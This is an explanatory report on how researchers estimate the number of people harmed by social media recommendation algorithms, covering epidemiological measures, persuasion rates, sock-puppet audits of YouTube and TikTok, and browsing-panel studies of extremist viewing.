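# Estimating how many people are harmed per unit of exposure to recommendation algorithms

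## From exposure to a number of people harmed

A recommender is the software that selects and orders the posts or videos a platform shows a user. YouTube, Facebook, X and TikTok all depend on one, because people upload far more each day than anyone could look at. The software typically gathers a pool of candidate items, predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or reply to each, and puts the most likely ones near the top. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* likewise describes social media feeds as the product of predictions about engagement. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, uses the term more broadly, for any fully or partly automated system that suggests information to users or determines its "relative order or prominence", including in search results.

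Researchers and regulators want to know how many people recommendation algorithms harm, for example by changing a belief for the worse, damaging someone's mental health or drawing someone towards extremism. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of social media users worldwide at nearly 5 billion, so even a very small risk per person could mean that a great many people are harmed. One approach, borrowed from the study of radiation and tobacco, is to estimate the harm done by each unit of exposure and multiply it by the amount of exposure.

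An estimate of the number of people harmed is a counterfactual claim about what the same people would have seen or become without the extra exposure. An estimate of 200 means that 200 people changed who would not have changed otherwise. A count of people who saw harmful videos does not establish this, and neither does a count of viewers who hold extreme views, since some of them held those views before watching.

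### The chain and an invented example

In its simplest form the calculation has three terms:

people harmed = users × extra exposures the recommender causes per user × probability of harm per exposure

Suppose a platform has one million users, and each watches 200 harmful videos a year. The recommender causes 20 of each user's views; users would have found the other 180 videos through searches, subscriptions or links from friends. If one view in 100,000 harms someone, the recommender causes 20 million extra views a year, and those views harm 200 people.

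The terms come from different kinds of evidence. Automated accounts that imitate users ("sock puppets") record what a platform recommends, and browsing panels record what real people watch. The probability of harm has to come from experiments or comparisons between people with more and less exposure. Researchers rarely measure all of this on the same platform, in the same year and with the same definitions, so most totals combine numbers from separate studies.

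The units matter because an exposure can mean an item shown, an item watched, or a stretch of time. If users watch only one in ten of the harmful videos they are shown, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per video watched is a risk of 1 in a million per video shown. A researcher who multiplies the risk per video watched by the number of videos shown will overestimate the number of people harmed by a factor of ten.

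Counting the people harmed also requires deciding how large a change counts as harm and finding out how many people changed by at least that much. Many studies instead report an average change on a scale, such as one point out of 100 in warmth towards the opposing party. That average could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that one person in fifty moved by fifty points and everyone else stayed the same.

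### What the multiplication takes for granted

In the example, every user has the same chance of harm. Suppose a tenth of the users are susceptible, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per view, and the rest are immune. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and if the recommender spreads its 20 million extra views evenly, the total is still 200. If half the extra views go to the susceptible tenth, each of those users receives 100 instead of 20, and the total rises to about 1,000. If all the extra views go to immune users, the total is zero. Multiplying averages gives the right answer only when exposure and susceptibility are unrelated, which is doubtful when a recommender learns from users' tastes.

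The example also assumes that the dose-response curve, the relation between the amount of exposure and the harm, is a straight line, so a user's first view carries the same risk as the two-hundredth. The result could be very different if harm begins only at a threshold. In the example, the recommender raises the number of videos each user views from 180 to 200. It would therefore cause all of the harm if the threshold were the 190th video, and none if it were the 250th.

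Finally, the calculation leaves out spillover, the effect of one person's exposure on people who were not exposed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate how large spillover can be with a harmless outcome, voting. In a nationwide experiment, Facebook let users in the United States announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The direct effect was 60,000 additional votes, and contagion through Facebook friends added another 280,000. Counting only the people who received the message would have captured less than a fifth of the total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that other feedback can instead dampen an effect or even reverse its direction.

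### Content, recommender and platform

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the 200 million harmful views in the example change 2,000 people, 200 of them because of the recommender. Both figures are correct, but public arguments about social media often treat the total effect of harmful views and the recommender's share of it as competing estimates of the same thing.

The content question is what watching an item does to a viewer, compared with not watching it. An experimenter can study this in a laboratory by showing people a video without a recommender. To learn what the recommender does, a researcher has to ask what the same users would have seen, and how they would have turned out, if the platform had ordered its items differently. The researcher also has to specify the alternative, such as a chronological feed or an earlier version of the software. The estimated harm can be negative, since a recommender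 may steer people away from harmful items they would otherwise have found. The platform question is broader still. It is how life with the service differs from life without it, including messages, comments, lost sleep and whatever people would have done instead.

The effect of a content feature can differ from the effect of a recommender that promotes it. If angry videos on a platform also tend to be short and political, a recommender that favors anger will deliver more short political videos too. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) separates the effect of one feature alone, such as anger, from the combined effect of content high in that feature as the deployed algorithm produces it, including any other features that accompany it. The paper treats the combined effect as the relevant quantity for a platform deciding whether to promote the feature.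 A laboratory test of anger alone would not measure that combined effect.

The recommender's influence can also become harder to separate from the user's own choices over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which YouTube's software infers a user's preferences from behavior, its recommendations may shift those preferences, and the software then learns from the shifted behavior. If a recommendation in March leads a user to search for a conspiracy video in June, the search looks like a free choice in June's data. A researcher who uses only that data will underestimate the recommender's influence.

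Trials in which people give up social media address only part of the platform question. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares the usual trial with an ideal trial of whether mass adoption of social media harmed American teenagers. In the usual trial, researchers ask people to quit, often after years of use, and follow them for one to three weeks while their friends keep using social media. The ideal trial would study a whole generation joining over a period of years. A teenager who quits alone may still suffer from what everyone else's use has done to friendships and the wider culture. Felton therefore considers a small benefit from quitting to be weak evidence against a large effect of mass adoption, but acknowledges that this argument only answers one objection and does not prove that the large effect exists. The individual trials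 remain useful to a person deciding whether to quit or a parent deciding whether to let a child join.

Some outcomes cannot be expressed as a number of people harmed. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts the outcomes in 144 articles by the level at which researchers measure them. It places radicalization at the level of the individual, where one can count the people affected. It places polarization at the level of the whole system because polarization describes how a population divides, so it has no obvious number of victims.

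### Measures borrowed from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a standard measure of an exposure's effect called the risk difference, which is the risk among exposed people minus the risk among comparable unexposed people. Its inverse, the number needed to harm, is how many people must be exposed, on average, for one more to be harmed. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the risk difference divided by the risk among exposed people, which gives the share of their cases that the exposure caused.

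Smoking provides real figures. *The Environment and Disease*, Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 address on how to tell causation from association, gives yearly death rates from lung cancer among doctors by the number of cigarettes they smoked. The last three columns below are calculated from those rates, assuming that smoking caused the excess deaths among smokers.

| Cigarettes a day | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Risk difference per 1,000 | Number needed to harm (smokers, for one year) | Attributable fraction |
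|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 88% |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 758 | 95% |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 2.20 | 455 | 97% |

A heavy smoker's added risk of dying from lung cancer in any one year was about 1 in 455, yet smoking accounted for nearly all lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers. Hill advised using absolute differences to estimate how many extra deaths an exposure causes, and ratios (here 8, 20 and 32 to 1) to judge whether it is a cause at all.

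In the invented example, the risk difference for a year of the recommender is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. The number needed to harm is therefore 5,000 users for a year, or 100,000 extra views. Calculating an attributable fraction also requires the total number of users with the changed belief. Suppose 5,000 users hold it at the end of the year, and 3,000 of them would have adopted it without any harmful videos. The videos then account for 2,000 of the 5,000, or 40 percent, and the recommender for 200, or 4 percent.

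Ratios and fractions depend on how common the outcome already is. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of smoking and cardiovascular disease. Few doubt that smoking is a cause, but the ratio is modest, partly because the disease is common among non-smokers too. Political beliefs and low mood are also common, so a recommender could change many people's beliefs or moods while barely altering the ratio between heavy and light users.

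A risk difference is also a net figure. If a video leads 300 people to adopt a belief and deters 100 who would otherwise have adopted it, the difference between the groups is 200. The risk difference matches the number of people harmed only if the exposure pushes nobody the other way.

### The persuasion rate

Economists who study the media use a related measure. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate in 2007, in a study of the American television channel Fox News. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behavior among those who received a message and were not already persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

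f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who adopt the behavior, eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would adopt the behavior with no message. In their example, a campaign posts leaflets urging people to vote, and turnout rises by only one percentage point. If 10 percent of the treatment group received a leaflet and 80 percent would have voted anyway, then 2 percent of the group received a leaflet and would not otherwise have voted. The leaflets persuaded half of those people (0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 percent).

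Correcting for exposure can reconcile studies that seem to disagree. Access to Fox News raised the Republican vote share by about 0.4 percentage points, access to an independent Russian station raised the opposition's by 2.2 points, and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* raised the Democratic share by 11.2 points. The largest effect is 28 times the smallest. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report persuasion rates, which correct for exposure, of 11.6, 10.2 and 20 percent respectively.

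None of these rates can go into the chain as a probability per view. "Exposure" to Fox News meant belonging to the channel's audience in towns whose cable systems had added it between 1996 and 2000, rather than watching one clip. A rate of 11.6 percent per audience member could therefore be consistent with 1 in 100,000 per video.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, found that when people differ from one another, the formula does not in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population. Its first fraction describes people whose exposure changed because the message became available, while y0 describes everybody. For example, half the voters in a town might already vote Republican when a new channel attracts a tenth of the voters, all of them non-Republicans, and converts every one. The true rate among these viewers is 100 percent, but the formula gives 200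 percent. The abstract of the published version, which has the same title, concludes that the usual measure often overstates the causal rate.

The choice of denominator alone can make the same finding sound trivial or alarming. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish a forward rate from a backward rate. The forward rate is the share of people moved by the message among exposed people who would not have responded without it. The backward rate is the share who would not have responded without the message among exposed people who did respond, which makes it an attributable fraction. In the invented example, the videos changed 2,000 people. That is 0.2 percent of the 997,000 who would not otherwise have held the belief (the forward rate) and 40 percent of the 5,000 who now hold it (the backward rate).

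### What a dose-response gradient adds

All these measures assume that the exposure caused the difference, which is hard to show without an experiment. Hill listed nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal. One was a "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked daily, and Hill thought this added a great deal to the evidence that smokers died of the disease more often than non-smokers. Some other habit of smokers might explain why they died of it more often, but it could explain the gradient only if it also increased with the number of cigarettes smoked.

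Rothman and Greenland give an example of such a rival explanation. Down syndrome becomes more common with birth rank, from first child to second and so on, because later children tend to have older mothers and the risk rises with the mother's age. Birth rank itself has no effect. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, conclude that a gradient may deserve less weight than many people give it, because confounding, where a third factor drives both exposure and outcome, can easily produce one.

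The lack of a dose-response gradient also doesn't show that an exposure is harmless. Rothman and Greenland cite the drug DES, whose association with a vaginal cancer shows a single jump, possibly because every dose doctors gave was enough for the full effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* adds the example of inhaled corticosteroids for asthma, a presumably effective treatment for which researchers found no relation between dose and lung function.

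Recommenders make dose-response gradients especially hard to interpret, because the software sets the dose partly by predicting what each user already wants. Someone with extremist sympathies will click on extremist videos, receive more of them and watch more of them. Heavier viewers would then hold more extreme views even if no video had changed anyone's mind. Measuring people's views before exposure removes only some of this difficulty, since the software may respond to inclinations that a questionnaire misses. Randomly assigning the dose removes more of it, because chance then decides who sees more.

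## What automated accounts show about recommendations

A sock puppet is an automated account that watches whatever the researcher chooses. If two groups of sock puppets receive different recommendations, the difference must therefore come from the viewing histories the researcher gave them or from chance. This avoids a problem with studying real people, whose exposure depends partly on what the recommender predicts they already want, but the results describe invented users.

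### How an audit works

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) describe the usual audit procedure in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*. The researcher sets up accounts, or browsers whose cookies let YouTube recognize them on each visit, and has each one watch a set of training videos, such as clips from conservative news channels. Each account then opens a starting video, the seed, and follows the recommendations from there by a fixed rule, such as taking the top suggestion every time for ten or twenty steps. The researcher records and labels the recommendations along the way, then compares accounts that had different training. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, plays one video after another instead of offering a list, so the rule there sets which videos the account watches to the end, likes or skips.

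Studies that use automated accounts usually measure the share of recommendations that are harmful, or the number of steps or minutes before the first harmful one appears. The first harmful video can appear quickly even when such videos are rare. If they make up 2 percent of a feed, an account that scrolls through 50 videos has a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one.

Both numbers count the items a platform shows to an account that behaves in a certain way. An audit cannot measure what share of those items real people would watch. It also cannot measure the probability of harm per view, because an automated account has no beliefs or moods to change.

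### How often YouTube recommended extreme channels

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) did what they believed was the first large quantitative audit of radicalization on the platform. They sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was made up of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied embracing them, and the "alt-right" promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. Between May and July 2019, the team collected more than two million video recommendations and over 10,000 channel recommendations, which YouTube also made at the time.

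One study used no trained accounts, so the recommendations were not personalized. It mapped which channels led to which and simulated a viewer who took five random steps across the map, following common recommendations more often than rare ones. When following channel recommendations, the simulated viewer came across an alt-right channel about 4 percent of the time starting from an alt-lite channel, and 1.5 percent of the time starting from an Intellectual Dark Web channel. When the viewer started from the alt-lite and followed video recommendations instead, the rate was about 0.05 percent.

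The estimate therefore differed by a factor of 80 depending on whether the simulated viewer followed video or channel recommendations. Even 0.05 percent is probably too high for someone who clicks at random, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the study, which the simulated viewer could not follow. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the channel simulation more realistic for this reason.

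Ribeiro and colleagues also examined 72 million comments and found that many people who had at first commented only on the milder channels later commented on alt-right ones. They took this as strong evidence that users were becoming radicalized, but acknowledged that it gave little insight into the cause. They also acknowledged that the recommendations could look completely different with personalization.

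*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) added personalization. The team ran 100,000 sock puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each watched 100 videos that matched its group's politics, for 30 seconds each, and then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions from a seed video for 20 steps. The team identified problematic recommendations using lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labeled with categories such as "Alt-right", "Conspiracy" and "QAnon".

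These channels accounted for 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and a peak of 2.5 percent at the tenth. Yet 36.1 percent of the sock puppets received at least one such recommendation.

The two figures are compatible because a small chance at each step adds up. If an account received one recommendation at each of 20 steps, each with a 2 percent chance of being problematic, about a third of accounts would receive at least one problematic recommendation. This audit could therefore produce both a headline that more than a third of users encounter extremist channels and one that at least 97.5 percent of recommendations are free of them.

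The share of recommendations that are problematic is the easier figure to use for estimating harm, because a researcher can multiply it by the number of recommendations people see. The share of accounts that receive any problematic recommendations depends on how long the researcher runs them, and it counts an account that received one the same as an account that received ten. It does help show how unevenly exposure is spread. Haroon and colleagues counted about 90,000 problematic recommendations, or 0.9 per sock puppet. Nearly two thirds of the sock puppets received none, so the others must have received about 2.5 each on average. This unevenness matters if harm begins only above some threshold of exposure.

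Political viewing history made a modest difference. In the very-right group, 40 percent of accounts received at least one problematic recommendation, compared with 32 percent in the left and center groups, so most of the exposure would have occurred whatever the accounts had watched in training. History mattered more on the homepage, where the top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 percent of very-right accounts and 24.1 percent of centrist ones.

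### Feeds that respond to every like

Short-video feeds react to likes and skips within minutes, so the rule an account follows for clicking can matter even more there. *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), a study from Dublin City University, looked for content from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups. The researchers operated ten accounts by hand on ten blank smartphones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts imitated boys of 16 and 18 with typical interests such as football and gaming, two imitated boys of the same ages who were curious about the manosphere, and one control account engaged with nothing in particular.

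Each account went through eight rounds of 50 videos. Between rounds, the researchers searched for a term, such as "Gym tips" for the typical boys or "Andrew Tate" (a manosphere influencer) for the curious ones, and watched and liked the top five results. They also watched and liked any video in the feed that they judged problematic. The table shows the share of each round's videos that they classed as toxic.

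| Account | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, typical, 16 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 88% |
| TikTok, typical, 18 | 0% | 16% | 46% | 64% |
| TikTok, curious, 16 | 2% | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| TikTok, curious, 18 | 0% | 8% | 44% | 76% |
| Shorts, typical, 16 | 0% | 8% | 76% | 60% |
| Shorts, typical, 18 | 6% | 56% | 98% | 72% |
| Shorts, curious, 16 | 0% | 70% | 88% | 88% |
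| Shorts, curious, 18 | 20% | 62% | 78% | 78% |

The last column averages 71.5 percent for TikTok and 74.5 percent for Shorts, slightly below the 76 and 78 percent in the study's summary. Over all eight rounds, the averages were 34.7 percent for TikTok and 61.5 percent for Shorts.

All eight accounts moved in the same direction and by a large amount, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had liked every toxic video that came up and, apart from search results, little else. The study therefore shows how fast a feed fills with such videos for a boy who likes all of them, but not what happens to a boy who watches one out of curiosity and scrolls past the next. The searches also make the rise harder to interpret. The 16-year-old typical account on Shorts went from 8 percent to 76 percent after the researchers searched for "Hot girls" and liked the results, but a single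 account is not enough to tell whether that search, the earlier likes or something else caused the jump. The first round is better evidence of what the platforms offer unprompted. Two of the Shorts accounts received manosphere videos within about two minutes, before any search.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns how to steer a TikTok feed toward a chosen target. The program classifies each video by topic and mood, then likes it, watches it or skips it. It scores each action by how close the next video comes to the target, and learns which actions steer the feed most efficiently. In one experiment, it drew twice as much negative mental-health content as a control. A regulator could use such a program to test how easily a feed can be steered. For an estimate of harm, however, its results are close to a worst case, because few people try to make their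 feed as negative as possible.

The opposite can happen when the simulated user also has a harmless hobby. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 accounts in the United States in September 2025 and January 2026 and recorded more than 80,000 different videos. Each account searched for and watched 25 videos on a polarizing topic, waited a day, and then used the For You page for up to an hour a day. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged which videos matched the account's interests, and the account watched those to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Most of the accounts did the same with cooking videos.

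Over 15 days, the eight accounts trained on US politics received 5,117 political videos, which made up roughly 60 to 80 percent of their feeds after the first day. The eight accounts trained on flat-earth content received 735 videos on that topic, the eight trained on vaccines received 126, and the eight trained on climate received only 6. Cooking videos filled most of those feeds instead. Accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos received an average of about two videos on vaccines, for or against, over the whole period.

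The researchers trained another 32 accounts on both cooking and a polarizing topic. Cooking then dominated every feed, and even politics shrank to a small number of videos. The period, the platform and the rule for liking videos were the same, so the large difference for politics came from whether the simulated user started with a second interest, and most real people have several interests.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok treats topics prone to misinformation differently from politics. Popularity alone does not seem to explain the difference, since the top hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. The Dublin accounts may have produced such different results because they used the platforms about two years earlier, pursued another topic, or did not regularly like cooking videos. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

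### Training, login and browsing elsewhere

Chandio and colleagues tested design choices on YouTube one at a time by running matched sock puppets side by side. Each sock puppet trained on either 32 mainstream videos or 32 obscure ones on the same topics, then started from a popular or an obscure seed video. Swapping the seed changed the average popularity of the recommendations by 1.5 to 2.9 million views, while swapping all 32 training videos changed it by 0.8 to 1.8 million. YouTube evidently gave the latest video much more weight than earlier ones. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step of following recommendations and 6 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels.

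Chandio and colleagues found no detectable difference when a sock puppet logged in rather than relying on cookies, watched all of a video rather than a tenth of it, or clicked on a link rather than loading the address directly. This is reassuring about the results of Haroon and colleagues, whose sock puppets did not log in and watched only 30 seconds of each training video. The evidence is thin, though, because each test compared only a handful of matched runs. The result for watching half rather than a quarter of each video was compatible with anything from a drop of 3.5 million views to a rise of 1.5 million, which includes effects as large as some of those from changing the seed. The tests also measured only popularity, variety and subject matter, not the share of harmful videos.

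In two audits from 2023, Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations lean left in the United States, while Haroon and colleagues found signs of a lean to the right. The teams chose seeds differently, handled accounts differently and watched different fractions of each video. Chandio and colleagues list all of these as possible reasons for the disagreement, but their own tests suggest that the choice of seeds may be the main one.

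Most audits also train accounts only on the platform, but Google's privacy policy allows the company to personalize recommendations using activity on other websites that carry its tools. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) used 100 sock puppets to test whether this affects YouTube. Most of them visited 20 news articles a day for five days and then collected the suggestions on YouTube's homepage. Some read partisan news outlets, some read articles that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, and a control group read nothing. The team ran the experiment in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocked it.

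In Chrome, but not in Brave, the recommended videos became more similar to claims that PolitiFact had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The results are preliminary and the shift is tiny. The measure compares a video's text with a claim's text, so a video debunking the claim could score about as high as one spreading it. It also doesn't show how many extra misleading videos were recommended, a number that could go into an estimate of harm. If the effect is real, though, an audit that trains accounts only on YouTube leaves out part of what determines a real person's recommendations.

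### What counts as a harmful recommendation

The choice of labels can change the result as much as any of this. Baker and colleagues' "toxic" category included "alpha masculinity", videos that promote rigid ideals of dominance, physical strength and emotional restraint. Many of these were motivational clips about discipline and money. Counting only the videos coded as misogynist or anti-feminist would cut the overall share from 61.5 to 23.9 percent on Shorts and from 34.7 to 8.3 percent on TikTok. The wider definition is defensible, since the researchers regard self-help as how influencers such as Tate now reach boys. But someone who takes a probability of harm from a study of openly misogynist videos should not multiply it by the wider count.

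On YouTube, researchers have often labeled whole channels, which is easy but crude. A channel that posts one conspiracy video a month counts the same as one that posts nothing else. The categories also vary in severity, and studies differ in which ones they count. Ribeiro and colleagues treated only the alt-right as extreme and placed Joe Rogan's popular podcast in the Intellectual Dark Web. Haroon and colleagues included the whole Intellectual Dark Web category in their problematic list, along with "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative". Lists can also miss problematic channels. At the first step, 37.9 percent of recommended channels appeared somewhere in the earlier researchers' lists, whether as problematic or not, but by the twentieth step only 21.6 percent did. Haroon and colleagues think this drop in coverage explains why the problematic share seemed to fall after step ten.

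They also scored the slant of each video by looking at who had tweeted it and which well-known partisans those people followed. The score was the number of right-wing partisans followed minus the number of left-wing ones, divided by the total, so it ran from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Along the trail, the average rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right sock puppets and went from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. By this measure, the recommendations hardly drifted towards extremes, even though the share of problematic channels had doubled.

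However, the slant averages could not have moved very far. For the very-right sock puppets, they covered only videos that already scored at least 0.6, so they could show whether very-right videos became more extreme but not whether they became more common. The share of very-right recommendations to these sock puppets was 37 percent higher at the end of the trail than at the start. For very-left sock puppets, the share of very-left recommendations stayed about the same.

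Language models can label every video, but even a low error rate can matter when the content is rare. Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos that people had labeled and found that it identified the topic correctly 95 to 98 percent of the time. A model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a feed of 10,000 videos would add 100 false cases, almost as many as the 126 vaccine videos the team found. The team found only 6 climate videos, which suggests that the model made far fewer false detections than that for at least one topic.

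### What happened when researchers repeated TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier work, chiefly two audits published in 2022 and 2024. The published code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. One of the audits had trained accounts on a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed its web pages and added more advertising, which now made up about a quarter of the items. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts during the audit and fifteen afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up.

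The earlier researchers had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues ran a new audit and found that watching videos had the most influence, especially when an account played a video several times. Accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were 35 percent similar on average in the 2022 audit and 10 percent similar in the new one, which measured similarity by shared hashtags. The large differences between such accounts are a reason for caution about comparing single accounts, such as the Dublin study's typical and curious boys.

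Some of the change may have come from the website rather than the recommender. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their sock puppets. The records matched the watch histories almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same records were missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. If the recommender never received the follows, the audit could not measure their influence. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts' likes may have gone unrecorded too. Both the Dublin researchers and Le and colleagues used phones.

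The choice of measure also changed whether location looked decisive or moderately important. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, most feeds in other countries were about ten times less similar to American feeds than American feeds were to one another. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common. By that measure, most feeds in other countries were about 65 percent similar to American feeds, compared with 80 to 90 percent among American feeds.

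Mosnar and colleagues did get consistent results when they repeated some of their own tests within a short time. So an audit can be reliable for the weeks in which it runs but a poor guide to the same platform three years later. A researcher who combines a share of harmful recommendations from 2019 with viewing figures from 2026 is assuming that the platform's recommendations have stayed stable, which these results contradict.

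### The case for controlled accounts

Sock puppets are artificial, but auditors have a good reason to use them. Haroon and colleagues argue that studies of real viewing cannot separate the recommender's role from the user's own actions. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), an audit of abortion videos on YouTube, makes the same point, and Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* likewise notes that researchers cannot isolate what users wanted from the watch histories they donate. Users' own tastes cannot explain the gap between 40 and 32 percent in Haroon and colleagues' audit, because the researchers chose everything the sock puppets watched.

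Such a comparison isolates how the recommender responds to a particular history. It does not measure how much exposure the recommender adds, because every sock puppet uses the recommender and none shows what the same user would have watched without it. Later researchers have built bots that start from real people's histories to try to estimate this added exposure.

The results also depend on the fixed rule the accounts follow. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their sock puppets always followed the up-next suggestion, so the audit shows what would happen if users did the same. A different rule can even reverse the conclusion. In a 2023 simulation by Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, as described by Chandio and colleagues, a user who blindly followed up-next suggestions saw more and more niche content, but the recommender made niche content less prominent for a user who chose according to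 preference. Haroon and colleagues' figure of 2.5 percent applies to someone who has accepted YouTube's suggestion about ten times in a row, and we would need records of real viewing to find out how many people do that.

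## What browsing panels show about viewing

A browsing panel is a group of people who let researchers record their web activity. These records can show how often people watch harmful videos, and how often they do so after a recommendation. Sock puppets can't show this because they follow recommendations by a fixed rule, while people ignore most recommendations and reach many videos by other routes.

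### How a panel works

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) covers a US panel from 21 July to 31 December 2020. YouGov surveyed 4,000 people. Half formed a nationally representative sample, 1,000 had expressed strong racial resentment or hostility towards women in a 2018 survey, and 1,000 said they used YouTube at least several times a day. Those who used Chrome or Firefox could install a browser extension for extra pay. The researchers followed the 1,181 people who did for a median of 133 days.

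The extension logged the address of every page visited, the time, and which tab was in front. On YouTube, it also saved a copy of each page, which showed the recommendations beside the video (usually 20) and whether the person subscribed to the channel. The researchers could therefore compare what YouTube recommended with what people chose. For 851 participants, they could also compare viewing with attitudes recorded in 2018.

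People who agree to such recording differ from people who refuse. About 39 percent of the representative group installed the extension, but fewer than 10 percent of the resentful group did. Chen and colleagues used YouGov's survey weights, which count some participants more heavily so that the panel better resembles the adult population, but the weights cannot fully correct for who took part. An earlier version of the study, also titled *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), shows that Democrats made up 51 percent of the panel even after weighting, compared with 37 percent of everyone surveyed. If people who refused watch more extremist videos than otherwise similar people who agreed, the panel will underestimate viewing. The extension also did not record viewing on phones or in other browsers.

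People might change what they watch if they know their browsing is being recorded. The 2022 version checked this using the browser history from the three months before installation. It found no clear change in the share of time people spent on the channels of interest, although the test could have missed a fall of almost one percentage point.

### Who watched extremist channels

Chen and colleagues classified channels using lists from earlier researchers, a journalist and the Anti-Defamation League, an organization that monitors extremism. Their 322 "alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and include men's rights channels, the Intellectual Dark Web and the alt-lite. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 26 percent of the time people spent watching this category. The 290 "extremist" channels include those the lists labeled white supremacist, alt-right or hateful.

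During the study, 15.4 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, 6.1 percent from an extremist channel, and 43.5 percent from a mainstream news channel. Alternative channels received 2.96 percent of all video views, and extremist channels received 0.51 percent.

In a panel of 1,181 people, 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative ones. The first figure represents about seven people, so it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval reaching up to 4.6 percent. These heavy viewers of extremist channels spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube overall, compared with 0.2 hours for all participants.

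Many of the others who count as exposed watched very little. People who saw an extremist video but subscribed to no extremist channel averaged 0.04 minutes a week on such videos, less than a minute over the whole study, while subscribers averaged 14.6 minutes a week. An estimate that assumed the same viewing time for all 6.1 percent would therefore be badly wrong.

Attitudes from 2018 predicted who watched. The researchers' model predicts 0.08 minutes of extremist videos a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, though the range around the second figure is 7 to 353 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing when the researchers considered it separately. Viewing in 2020 cannot have caused attitudes that people already held in 2018, but earlier viewing might have.

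### Counting rabbit hole events

Chen and colleagues also defined a rabbit hole event precisely enough to count. They started with every case where someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then added three conditions.

| Condition added at each step | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
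| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| All of these conditions, with an extremist channel at the end | 0.002% | 1.0% |

The three added conditions removed about 94 percent of the visits but only 59 percent of the people. Much of this difference arose because a fairly small number of subscribers followed many of the recommendations.

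Like Haroon and colleagues' audit, the last row could support two very different headlines. One video visit in 50,000 was a rabbit hole event that ended at an extremist channel, but one person in a hundred had such an event within about five months, because the panel recorded about 1.1 million video visits, or roughly 930 per person. The last row represents about 22 visits by about 12 people. Because so few people had these events, the 1.0 percent estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 0.3 to 1.8 percent.

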